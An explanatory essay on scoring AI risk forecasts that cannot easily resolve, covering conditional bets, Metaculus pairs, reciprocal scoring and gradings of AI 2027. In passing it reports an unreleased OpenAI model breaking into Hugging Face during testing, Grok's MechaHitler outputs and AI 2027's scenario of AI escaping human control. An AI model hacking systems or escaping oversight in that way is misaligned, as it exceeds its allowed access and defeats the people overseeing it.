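*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments, as a partial remedy for questions that are hard to score in the usual way. The test would show whether Blake understands Yael's view, but not which of them is right.

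### Questions that came due early

At least one of the cruxes has already happened. The mathematics question asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. An AI would count as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that prompts to it had produced the key pieces of the solution. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge guided the search, so the panel might debate whether the proof qualifies. There would be less to debate about Navier–Stokes, another Millennium problem, which an OpenAI model had solved two months earlier.

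The median concerned participant had given this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.64, so both groups did badly, but the sceptics did slightly better on a question about rapid AI progress.

In Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), the journalist Jonathan Benton asked what the proof meant. The participants had answered that question in 2023, and for most of them it meant very little. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the answer was yes, slightly lower than if it was no. The median sceptic put it at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. A concerned participant who now cites the proof as a reason for alarm is probably departing from their 2023 answer.

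They could have an honest reason. The question asked only whether an AI would do this by 2030, so participants had nowhere to record that a solution in 2026 is a bigger surprise than one in December 2029. An entry for a fast-moving field should therefore state a view for an early yes as well as a late one.

Another crux has partly come true. The question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million to develop, after it sought power in one of several listed ways. Autonomous hacking is one of those ways, and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. But the crux also requires OpenAI to have tried to disable or destroy the model, and tightening controls on its research systems is not the same thing. This was among the sceptics' most informative questions, so it deserves a formal ruling.

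The question about alignment researchers is still open. Paul Christiano is one of the five people named in it. In November 2026 he warned of a high risk of takeover within three years, which hardly suggests that he will halve his estimate, but the other four could still settle the question without him.

Participants may not update as they promised. During the study, concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several lowered theirs when policymakers began to take notice. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking once questions start to resolve in 2030. The institute could start sooner with the mathematics question by asking the 22 participants for their current estimates before reminding them what they wrote in 2023.

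## Forecasts whose condition never occurs

Most answers in the 2023 study were conditional forecasts, which nobody can check if the condition never occurs. People make similar predictions in public. For example, someone might say that if, by the end of 2028, a company trains a model with 100 times the computing power used for today's largest, that model will be able to run a research project alone. If no company trains such a model by then, the forecast turns out neither right nor wrong.

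### The called-off bet

The statistician Bruno de Finetti described a bet that handles this case. A buyer pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if A happens. If B doesn't occur, the bet is off and the seller returns the 60 cents. Someone willing to take either side at that price thinks A has a 60% chance if B occurs. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, explain, de Finetti worried that people might choose their price by guessing what their opponent would do. He therefore proposed a penalty that needs no opponent:

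loss = (p − A)² if B occurs, and 0 if B does not occur

Here p is the announced probability of A, and A counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the Brier score, except that no penalty applies when the condition fails.

Honesty is still the best policy. If a forecaster believes that A has probability q once B occurs, but announces p, then:

expected loss = P(B) × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

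The factor P(B) shrinks the whole loss, but p = q still minimizes it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), by Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij, proves the same for any scoring rule under which honesty is the best strategy in ordinary forecasts. But if B is impossible, every p gives the same loss.

The incentive to report honestly shrinks as P(B) falls. Suppose B has a 2% chance of occurring, and a forecaster who believes 0.6 announces 0.9 to attract more attention. If B were certain, the exaggeration would add 0.3², or 0.09, to the forecaster's expected loss. With B at 2%, it adds only 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0018. If each point of loss cost the forecaster $1,000, exaggerating would cost $1.80.

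Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that even a small chance of being scored makes honest reporting the best strategy in theory, but also notes that working out what one believes takes effort, and $1.80 is too little to pay for much of it. An organiser could divide the penalty by P(B), which would restore the expected penalty to 0.09. However, someone would have to know P(B), and the penalty for one bad forecast could rise from 1 point to 50. Asking more questions also helps. With 100 independent conditions at 2% each, two should occur on average, though there is a 13% chance that none will.

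### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus has let people ask conditional questions since February 2023. A conditional pair links a "parent" question, which supplies the condition, to a "child" question, which supplies the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. In an example from Metaculus (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached 5% of the search market by March 2024. They gave a 44% chance if Bing didn't reach 5%.

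According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site annuls the branch whose condition doesn't occur and doesn't score it. It scores the other branch like any yes-or-no question once the outcome question resolves. If Bing had fallen short and Alphabet had dropped below $1 trillion, the 44% forecast for that branch would have received a Brier score of 0.31, and the 56% forecast for the other branch would not have been scored.

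A pair of conditional questions can reveal a disagreement that separate questions about each event don't show. Suppose two people both give Bing a 10% chance of success and Alphabet a 20% chance of falling. One thinks the events are unrelated and gives Alphabet a 20% chance of falling whether or not Bing succeeds. The other gives it a 65% chance if Bing succeeds and a 15% chance if Bing doesn't, which is also 20% overall.

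When the parent question is about an unlikely event, such as an AI breakthrough with a 2% chance, Metaculus will nearly always score what forecasters said would happen without it. Someone could build an excellent record even if their predictions about what would follow a breakthrough were never tested.

### Hiding behind conditions

Tetlock's experts often excused a failed prediction by saying that one of its conditions had not held. A forecaster can prepare this excuse in advance by stating the conditions in the forecast. For example, someone might make the bold-sounding forecast that "if computing power keeps growing, the data don't run out, no law interferes and no war breaks out, AI will do most office work by 2030." If each of the four conditions independently has a 70% chance of holding, there is only a 24% chance that all four will hold and the forecast can be tested.

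Vague conditions are worse, because the forecaster can decide afterwards whether they were met. Christiano's coin-flip forecast has this weakness, since it applied only if AI development continued as fast as possible. A sceptic who says that language models won't reach general intelligence "without some new idea" could similarly claim to have been right if one did, since almost any successful system will contain something new.

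A condition can also contain the outcome, as in "If AI escapes human control, governments will be unable to stop it", which is close to true by definition. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, therefore rules out any condition whose measurement overlaps with the outcome's.

The fix is to forecast the condition too, with a deadline so that everyone can tell when it has failed. Someone who gave B a 50% chance then loses 0.25 if B doesn't happen, even though the forecast about A no longer counts. The table shows the sum of the two losses for two people who both give A a 90% chance if B occurs.

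| What happens | Total loss for someone who gave B 50% | Total loss for someone who gave B 2% |
|---|---|---|
| B does not occur | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| B occurs and A follows | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| B occurs and A does not follow | 1.06 | 1.77 |

A forecaster who gives condition B only a 2% chance still risks little by exaggerating how likely A would be if B happened, but listeners who see the 2% know that the forecaster hardly expects B to happen. On Metaculus, the condition in a conditional pair, called the parent, must already exist as a separate question, so anyone who forecasts the pair can also forecast the condition.

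### Why a condition is not a cause

Even honest conditional forecasts can mislead people who use them to choose a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths if there is a mandate than if there isn't.

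The same could happen with AI laws. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is hard to control. Congress has a 60% chance of passing a strict law if AI is hard to control, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Without the law, the risk of a disaster is 20% if AI is hard to control and 1% if it isn't, and the law halves both risks. An honest forecaster should then put the risk at about 7% if the law passes and 4% if it doesn't, even though the law lowers the risk in both cases.

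Karger, Monrad and colleagues instead ask forecasters to imagine that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. The answers are estimates of the policy's effect, but nobody can observe one country both with and without a law, so no outcome can show whether the estimates were right.

### Outcomes that leave nobody to keep score

Some questions offer no way to reward a correct answer even though they have no condition. Metaculus now hosts McCaslin and colleagues' main question, which asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. If that happens, almost nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

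In a called-off bet, the forecaster can't gain by misstating the chance of A, because B alone determines whether the forecast counts. With extinction, the outcome being forecast determines whether the forecast counts. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is q and announces p is scored only if humanity survives, so the expected loss is (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p is 0, whatever the value of q. Someone who honestly says 20% loses 0.04 if humanity survives and gains nothing for being right if it doesn't. Lehmann compares this to paying an adviser at the end of the quarter for estimating the chance that the firm will go bankrupt before then. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the adviser does best by saying zero.

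Metaculus tries to avoid questions that can realistically resolve only one way. It had to discard one about whether any prediction market would cost its users at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have established a yes, but nobody had a practical way to establish a no, so shrewd forecasters had a reason to lean towards yes. A question about extinction gives them a reason to lean towards no, because nobody would be left to resolve it as yes.

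Other questions do resolve, but very late. Until 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could not fully score experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. Boeken and colleagues use the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise, which leads policymakers to introduce social distancing. In a simplified version, the government acts whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%, and acting always prevents a surge that would otherwise be certain. No probability the forecaster gives would be right, because at 90% the government acts and cases stay low, while at 10% it doesn't act and they surge.

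The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, that cases will surge without distancing and that they won't surge with it. Both are correct as long as the forecasts affect cases only through the government's decision. But a sensible government will then require distancing, so nobody will see whether cases would have surged without it, and the warning can't be scored.

When a predicted harm doesn't occur, the forecaster may say that people prevented it by heeding the warning. This can be true, but Dorothy Martin's group said much the same when the flood it predicted never came. The claim is more believable if people took the action the forecaster had named and the harm appeared where they didn't. Suppose someone warns that AI agents will break into hospital networks with a certain flaw, and half the hospitals fix it. Break-ins at the other hospitals would support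 the warning, but if those hospitals have none either, the repairs can't explain why the danger failed to appear.

Forecasters who influence decisions may also have a reason to lie. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker will choose whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chance is 50% for plan X and 25% for plan Y. An honest forecaster gets X chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives X a 20% chance and Y an honest 25%, the decision-maker picks Y, and the expected score improves to about 0.19 because Y's outcome is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries X.

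Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honesty if forecasts may influence, in any way, which condition occurs. One of their two partial solutions is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse plan attractive. This requires knowing roughly how much the plans differ, and it still doesn't reward accuracy about a plan nobody tries.

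The other solution is to subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. In the example, this would remove about 0.25 from the honest forecaster's expected loss and 0.19 from the liar's, leaving both at zero. Lying would no longer give an advantage, but it still wouldn't be penalized. The estimate requires at least two observations under each condition, so this method doesn't work for a catastrophe that happens only once.

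### Nearer questions

When a question resolves too late or not at all, the usual substitute is an earlier event linked to it. In their 2022 proposals for judging existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend using several early signs. Each should be strongly correlated with the distant outcome but only weakly with the others, so that they don't all measure the same thing.

In the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, accuracy on near-term questions did little to show whose forecasts about distant ones to trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then, and reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but on four AI benchmarks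 the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and more questions will resolve in 2030, so a link could still appear. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were especially worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, so questions that resolve early may not distinguish them from other forecasters. The researchers suspect that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far away. The pattern would also fit a reasonable belief that AI becomes dangerous only when it is much stronger.

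### Checking that forecasts fit together

A person's forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcomes are known. Suppose someone gives B a 50% chance, A a 90% chance if B occurs, and both together a 20% chance. The chance of both should be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. De Finetti showed that when forecasts contradict one another like this, some consistent set would score better whatever happened. In this example, changing the three forecasts to 40%, 78% and 31.2% would guarantee a better score.

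| What happens | Total loss, original forecasts | Total loss, consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| B does not occur | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| B occurs and A follows | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B occurs and A does not follow | 1.10 | 1.07 |

Forecasters can also learn from inconsistencies in their estimates. Molly describes starting with a 10% estimate, thinking through a related event, and finding that her answers implied 13%. She treats the gap as a sign that the event is worth thinking about, so she doesn't force the numbers to agree.

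Consistency is a weak test of accuracy, though. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain can adjust their other forecasts to be consistent with that belief, and so can someone who thinks it is almost impossible.

### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's judgement. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast. If forecasters all expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

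Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people who predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on 500 million after careful research, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero after no work at all. If everyone knows that one of them always does the research, the lazy answers can't win. Without such a person, nothing in the scoring favours the careful answer.

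Forecasters also have a reason to ignore facts that they think the other team doesn't know. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers, so organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

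Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people predicted Covid-19 figures, weather, share prices and oil prices for the end of the month. The researchers promised prizes to one group for accuracy and to another for matching a panel of superforecasters. They told a control group that winners would be drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

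| Group | Error of best guesses | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as rewarding accuracy on best guesses, but slightly worse when the researchers also counted people's high and low estimates. This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel with an excellent record, rather than working in two teams that predicted each other. The organisers scored that panel against real outcomes, which gave it a reason to be accurate. They could not do this for a question about extinction.

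A second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives various Covid-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but the forecasters underestimated the pandemic. Their median prediction for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

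Forecasters can agree because they read the same source, not only because they share an insight. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* welcomed reciprocal scoring but said that forecasters could match the best research on Covid-19 policies just by finding the same paper and repeating its results.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them, and concluded that the evidence was too "sparse and weak" to recommend using them yet. In one promising study, scoring people against a combined forecast improved their judgements of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In another study, people rewarded by a related method in a simple game soon learned to coordinate on false answers, and were less truthful than people paid a flat fee.

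Astral Codex Ten also discusses a chain of prediction markets. A market today would pay out according to the price of a similar market in five years, and so on until the last market paid out on the real result. This might work for a question such as whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. It wouldn't work for extinction, because traders in the last market would know that a bet on yes could never pay them. Its price would fall towards zero, and traders in every earlier market would expect that.

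Reciprocal scoring is most useful when added to questions that will eventually resolve. Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 pairing each slow question with a prediction of the other team's answer, so that forecasters get some feedback within days. They would rely on these quick scores only as far as the scores helped predict real outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the distant future. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised them for that even if they were right about AI.

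## Dated scenarios and how they were graded

A dated scenario tells a detailed story of how AI will develop and includes checkpoints, which are dated statements that people can check long before the story's ending. Describing the steps that lead to a distant catastrophe makes it easier to learn about that catastrophe from nearer events. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 3, 2025). In it, a fictional US company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. The systems automate its programming early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, the developers race ahead and lose control of the AI, and in the other they slow down.

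### What a good middle shows about the ending

Such a story is unlikely to come true in every detail. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 1%. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had put the chance of AIs developing the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. One wrong detail therefore doesn't refute the scenario, but a reader can check whether events are moving in the predicted direction, and how fast.

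A scenario's accurate early predictions support its ending only as far as the two are linked. Suppose someone gives AI a 40% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2027, a 50% chance of then quickly becoming superintelligent, and a 30% chance of escaping human control if it does. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of the bad ending. If AI did automate research on time, the first figure would rise to 100%, but the total only to 15%. Raising it further would take evidence about the two later steps, or a reason to trust the writers' judgement about them because they were right about the first.

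### The first official grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by giving each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI was valued at that amount in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

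Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The main results were as follows.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
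| How much AI speeds up software research | Rising from its level in early 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the team had thought it was at the start |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than that of GPT-4.5 |

The team judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. AI agents did appear in 2025, companies advertised them as personal assistants, and few people used them that way. But the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the team now estimated that the top US companies were at most two months apart.

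One prediction was hard to grade. The scenario said that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but a few months later xAI's Grok called itself MechaHitler. A footnote had excluded anything that users deliberately provoked. The team could fairly rely on this exception because it had written it in advance, but users had provoked only part of Grok's behaviour. The team called the incident a potential counterexample and gave no firmer verdict.

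### How much the grader decides

The 65% depends on how the team averaged its results. Averaging by category, such as revenue or computing power, gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The second method gives higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. AI Futures Project reasonably preferred the first method, though it gave lower figures, because it thought computing power was a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

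The choice between 65% and 84% affects the forecast as well as the grade. The scenario's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. At 84%, it would begin after 25 months, in May 2027. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved its own estimate of the start to mid-2028.

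The grade for coding time horizons depends even more on what counts as the prediction. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI completes with a given reliability. For 80% reliability, the team reported progress at both 1.04 and 0.66 times the predicted pace. The first figure compares actual progress with a typical result from the team's 2025 forecasting model, and the second compares it with the graph the team published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast, but 1.04 is more useful for judging whether the underlying model works.

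The speed-up of research was the hardest to grade because the team revised its estimate of the starting point. A METR experiment had found that programmers took longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, which the team had not known when it wrote the scenario. Suppose the team originally thought that AI was speeding up research by 10% and predicted 30% by the end of the year, then learned that the true figures were 0% at the start and 12% at the end. The increase would be 2 of the 20 predicted percentage points if measured from the original starting point, or 10% of the predicted pace, but 12 points, or 60% of the predicted pace, if measured from the corrected one.

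The team used its original estimate, and the item scored only 17%. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team attributed the low score mostly to the changed estimate, not to slow growth in the speed-up. AI Futures Project wrote elsewhere that this "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly. However, the scenario's starting level was wrong and would have misled a reader who relied on it.

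Grading a scenario by its pace also leaves no clear point at which it counts as wrong, because anyone can call a slow result "right but late", however slow it is. At 20% of the predicted pace, the takeoff in *AI 2027* would begin in 2034, and few people would say that the scenario had been right. The team could fix this by naming a pace below which it would abandon the scenario instead of moving its dates back.

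### A scenario faster than its writers expected

Most of the AI 2027 team expected events to take longer than the scenario's title suggests. On publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, described it as something like "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team saw roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff had already moved from 2027 to 2028, although 2027 was still the year he thought most likely. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining this.

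A pace of 65% is therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected. If the middle of the scenario's takeoff is mid-2027 and his own median was mid-2028, he expected the scenario's 27 months to take 39, a pace of 69%. Critics who treat any delay as a failed forecast are ignoring what he said at the time. But separating the scenario from the medians also protects the team, which can take credit if events keep up with the story and point to its medians if they don't. It would be fairer to grade the medians too, and the team does publish them. Kokotajlo has also let bad results count against his view. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for AGI moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025, after a disappointing few months.

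### Outside gradings

Other people have graded the scenario with their own methods. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after the scenario was published, checked its prediction for OSWorld, a test of using a computer. On October 3, 2025, an AI system beat the score predicted for August. Progress was therefore at 66% of the predicted pace if the deadline was August 1, or 82% if it was August 31. The system made ten attempts with GPT-5 and picked the best. It was also scored on a revised version of the test, which the writer considered interchangeable with the original. A stricter grader could have rejected the result for either reason.

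An independent tracker divided the scenario into 53 predictions. By April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging", which means there was some evidence but too little for a verdict, and 9 were not yet testable. The tracker's headline figure was 51%, which counts the 27 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track. The figure would be 26% if it counted only confirmed predictions, and 87% if it left the emerging and untestable ones out of the total.

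| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed only, out of all 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track, out of all 53 | 51% |
| The same, without the 9 that nobody can test yet | 61% |
| The same, without the 13 "emerging" ones either | 87% |

Predictions about 2027 count as failures in the 51% figure, which is unfair to the scenario. The 87% figure excludes every doubtful case, which is too generous if the grader tends to call late predictions "emerging" instead of "behind". That may have happened here, because the tracker's author wrote that most predictions about capabilities were running late, yet only four predictions of any kind were marked as behind. "On track" is also a forecast, since a prediction for 2027 can be on track in April 2026 and still fail.

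In the tracker, predictions about security and government often came true early, even when those about test scores came true late. A single average hides this difference. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before an AI in the story could do this.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The team graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This range is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the two figures cover different predictions. The team had dropped the test-score predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and had split the speed-up of research into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems.

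Dropping old items is reasonable when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but less so when grading the forecast, because the SWE-bench miss was one of the scenario's worst and later events could not undo it. A grader who wants to do both can publish one score for the latest period and another for all predictions that have come due.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported other misses. In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and pours resources into computing power. The team saw no sign of this. It also doubted that any leading US company had reached the level of security the scenario gave OpenBrain. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, since the survey it had chosen showed no increase. The team thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether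 it should have picked a better measure. It may be right, but it still counted the prediction as an error, as it should have, because it had chosen the survey itself.

Three months later, the speed-up of research went from the scenario's worst result to one of its best. On November 5, METR published the findings of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

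The same finding that supported the story showed that the team's forecasting model, which the team had been relying on for its dates, was badly wrong. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The team now thinks that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and it gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

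The result behind this change is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If the estimate is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have contributed a speed-up of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI deserves so much of the credit for faster progress, though he had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. According to one model he cites, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

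Tadepalli also distrusts what researchers report about themselves. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI sped up their own work by a factor of up to 12. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of an older model, they typically answered 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power. He estimates that this corresponds to a factor of only about 1.3. Asking what people would trade is a better test than asking how productive they feel, because exaggeration is easier to notice.

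### Checkpoints due at the end of 2026

In February the team listed the figures it would watch this year. Most of them come due on December 31.

| Checkpoint | Scenario's figure for the end of 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Almost certainly met |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About on track when the team last commented |
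| Coding time horizon at 80% reliability | About three working weeks, or about a year | Unclear |
| Speed-up of software research | 1.9 times | Ahead, if METR's central estimate is right |

The revenue prediction is the scenario's best so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July, so the larger company had at least $50 billion. In August the team assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing at least fivefold a year. At that rate, revenue would grow from $50 billion to $55 billion in about three weeks.

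The team's two models give different predictions for the time horizon. Its 2025 model implies about three working weeks if events keep to the scenario's pace, and its newer model implies about a year. A horizon of three months would exceed the first prediction and fall far short of the second, so the team should say before the new year which one it will grade. There may be no usable measurement anyway, since METR could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities in June.

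The scenario's speed-up of 1.9 is for software research alone, while the 1.7 that the team derived from METR's report is for AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from extra computing power. An overall speed-up of 1.7 therefore implies a larger one in software research.

### Two earlier forecasts

In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier year-by-year scenario published in 2021, Kokotajlo predicted more than a year before ChatGPT that chatbots would become popular. He also predicted that AI propaganda would become powerful, but Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* team as acknowledging that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". When introducing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had meant to continue the 2021 essay to AGI and beyond, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. Because the essay ended before a takeoff began, its successes are good evidence that he can foresee several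 years of ordinary progress but no evidence about a takeoff.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the US government would eventually run an AGI project. A scorecard published two years later graded eight of his claims. It rated three as on track: the growth of computing power and algorithms, the huge sums invested in data centres, and models that outperform college graduates at office work. AGI by 2027 and the government project were still open, and it was too early to grade an intelligence explosion or superintelligence.

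The scorecard judged one claim wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected freely available models to fall behind as companies kept their methods secret, but Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the best private ones. His defenders could answer that the very best models are still private. The scorecard rejected that narrower reading because Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories depended on the broader one. It tried to grade the claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it.

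The author also stated in advance what would change the verdicts. For example, the claim about freely available models would go back to "open" if they fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. Few graders do this, and it makes their own judgement testable. The verdict on AI revenue is already out of date. The author did not count it as a success because revenue was well below Aschenbrenner's figure of about $100 billion a year, but Todd's total for two companies reached that amount in July.

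### Easy beginnings and an untested end

A common objection to all these grades is that the early checkpoints were easy. *AI 2027* made its predictions for mid-2025 only a few months ahead, and AI Futures Project admits that the scenario's description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario was published. Including such items raises a scenario's score without showing foresight.

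Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts helps to separate the easy predictions from the hard ones. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, participants expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about that test, so its error does little to distinguish it from other forecasts. It did better than most forecasters on revenue. Its figure for the leading company was only 10% too low, while the survey participants underestimated AI companies' total revenue by about half.

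Revenue still has little to do with the disputed part of the scenario. Someone can expect AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars and doubt that it will escape control. The speed-up of research is more relevant, because the takeoff depends on it, but Tadepalli points out that it bears only on whether AI can automate AI research. Many people who expect slower progress accept that it might, but they think the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that excels at everything, will be delayed by obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, and none of the gradings has tested the predicted loss of control.

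The predicted takeoff should be tested soon. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace human researchers, readers will be able to see that the team's latest forecast failed without having to calculate a pace of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the team is right to expect faster progress but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so even people who share the team's general outlook disagree about the timing.

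Since August, the team has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and in November it called for an industry-wide pause. If companies and governments agree to a pause, the condition won't be met, and nobody will be able to tell whether the takeoff would have happened when forecast.

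## Bets and forecasts judged when they come due

AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of events with the pace it predicted, but a bet has to be settled in favor of one side. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's bet on general intelligence comes due at the end of 2027, and the result will depend heavily on its judges.

### Ten tasks and three prizes

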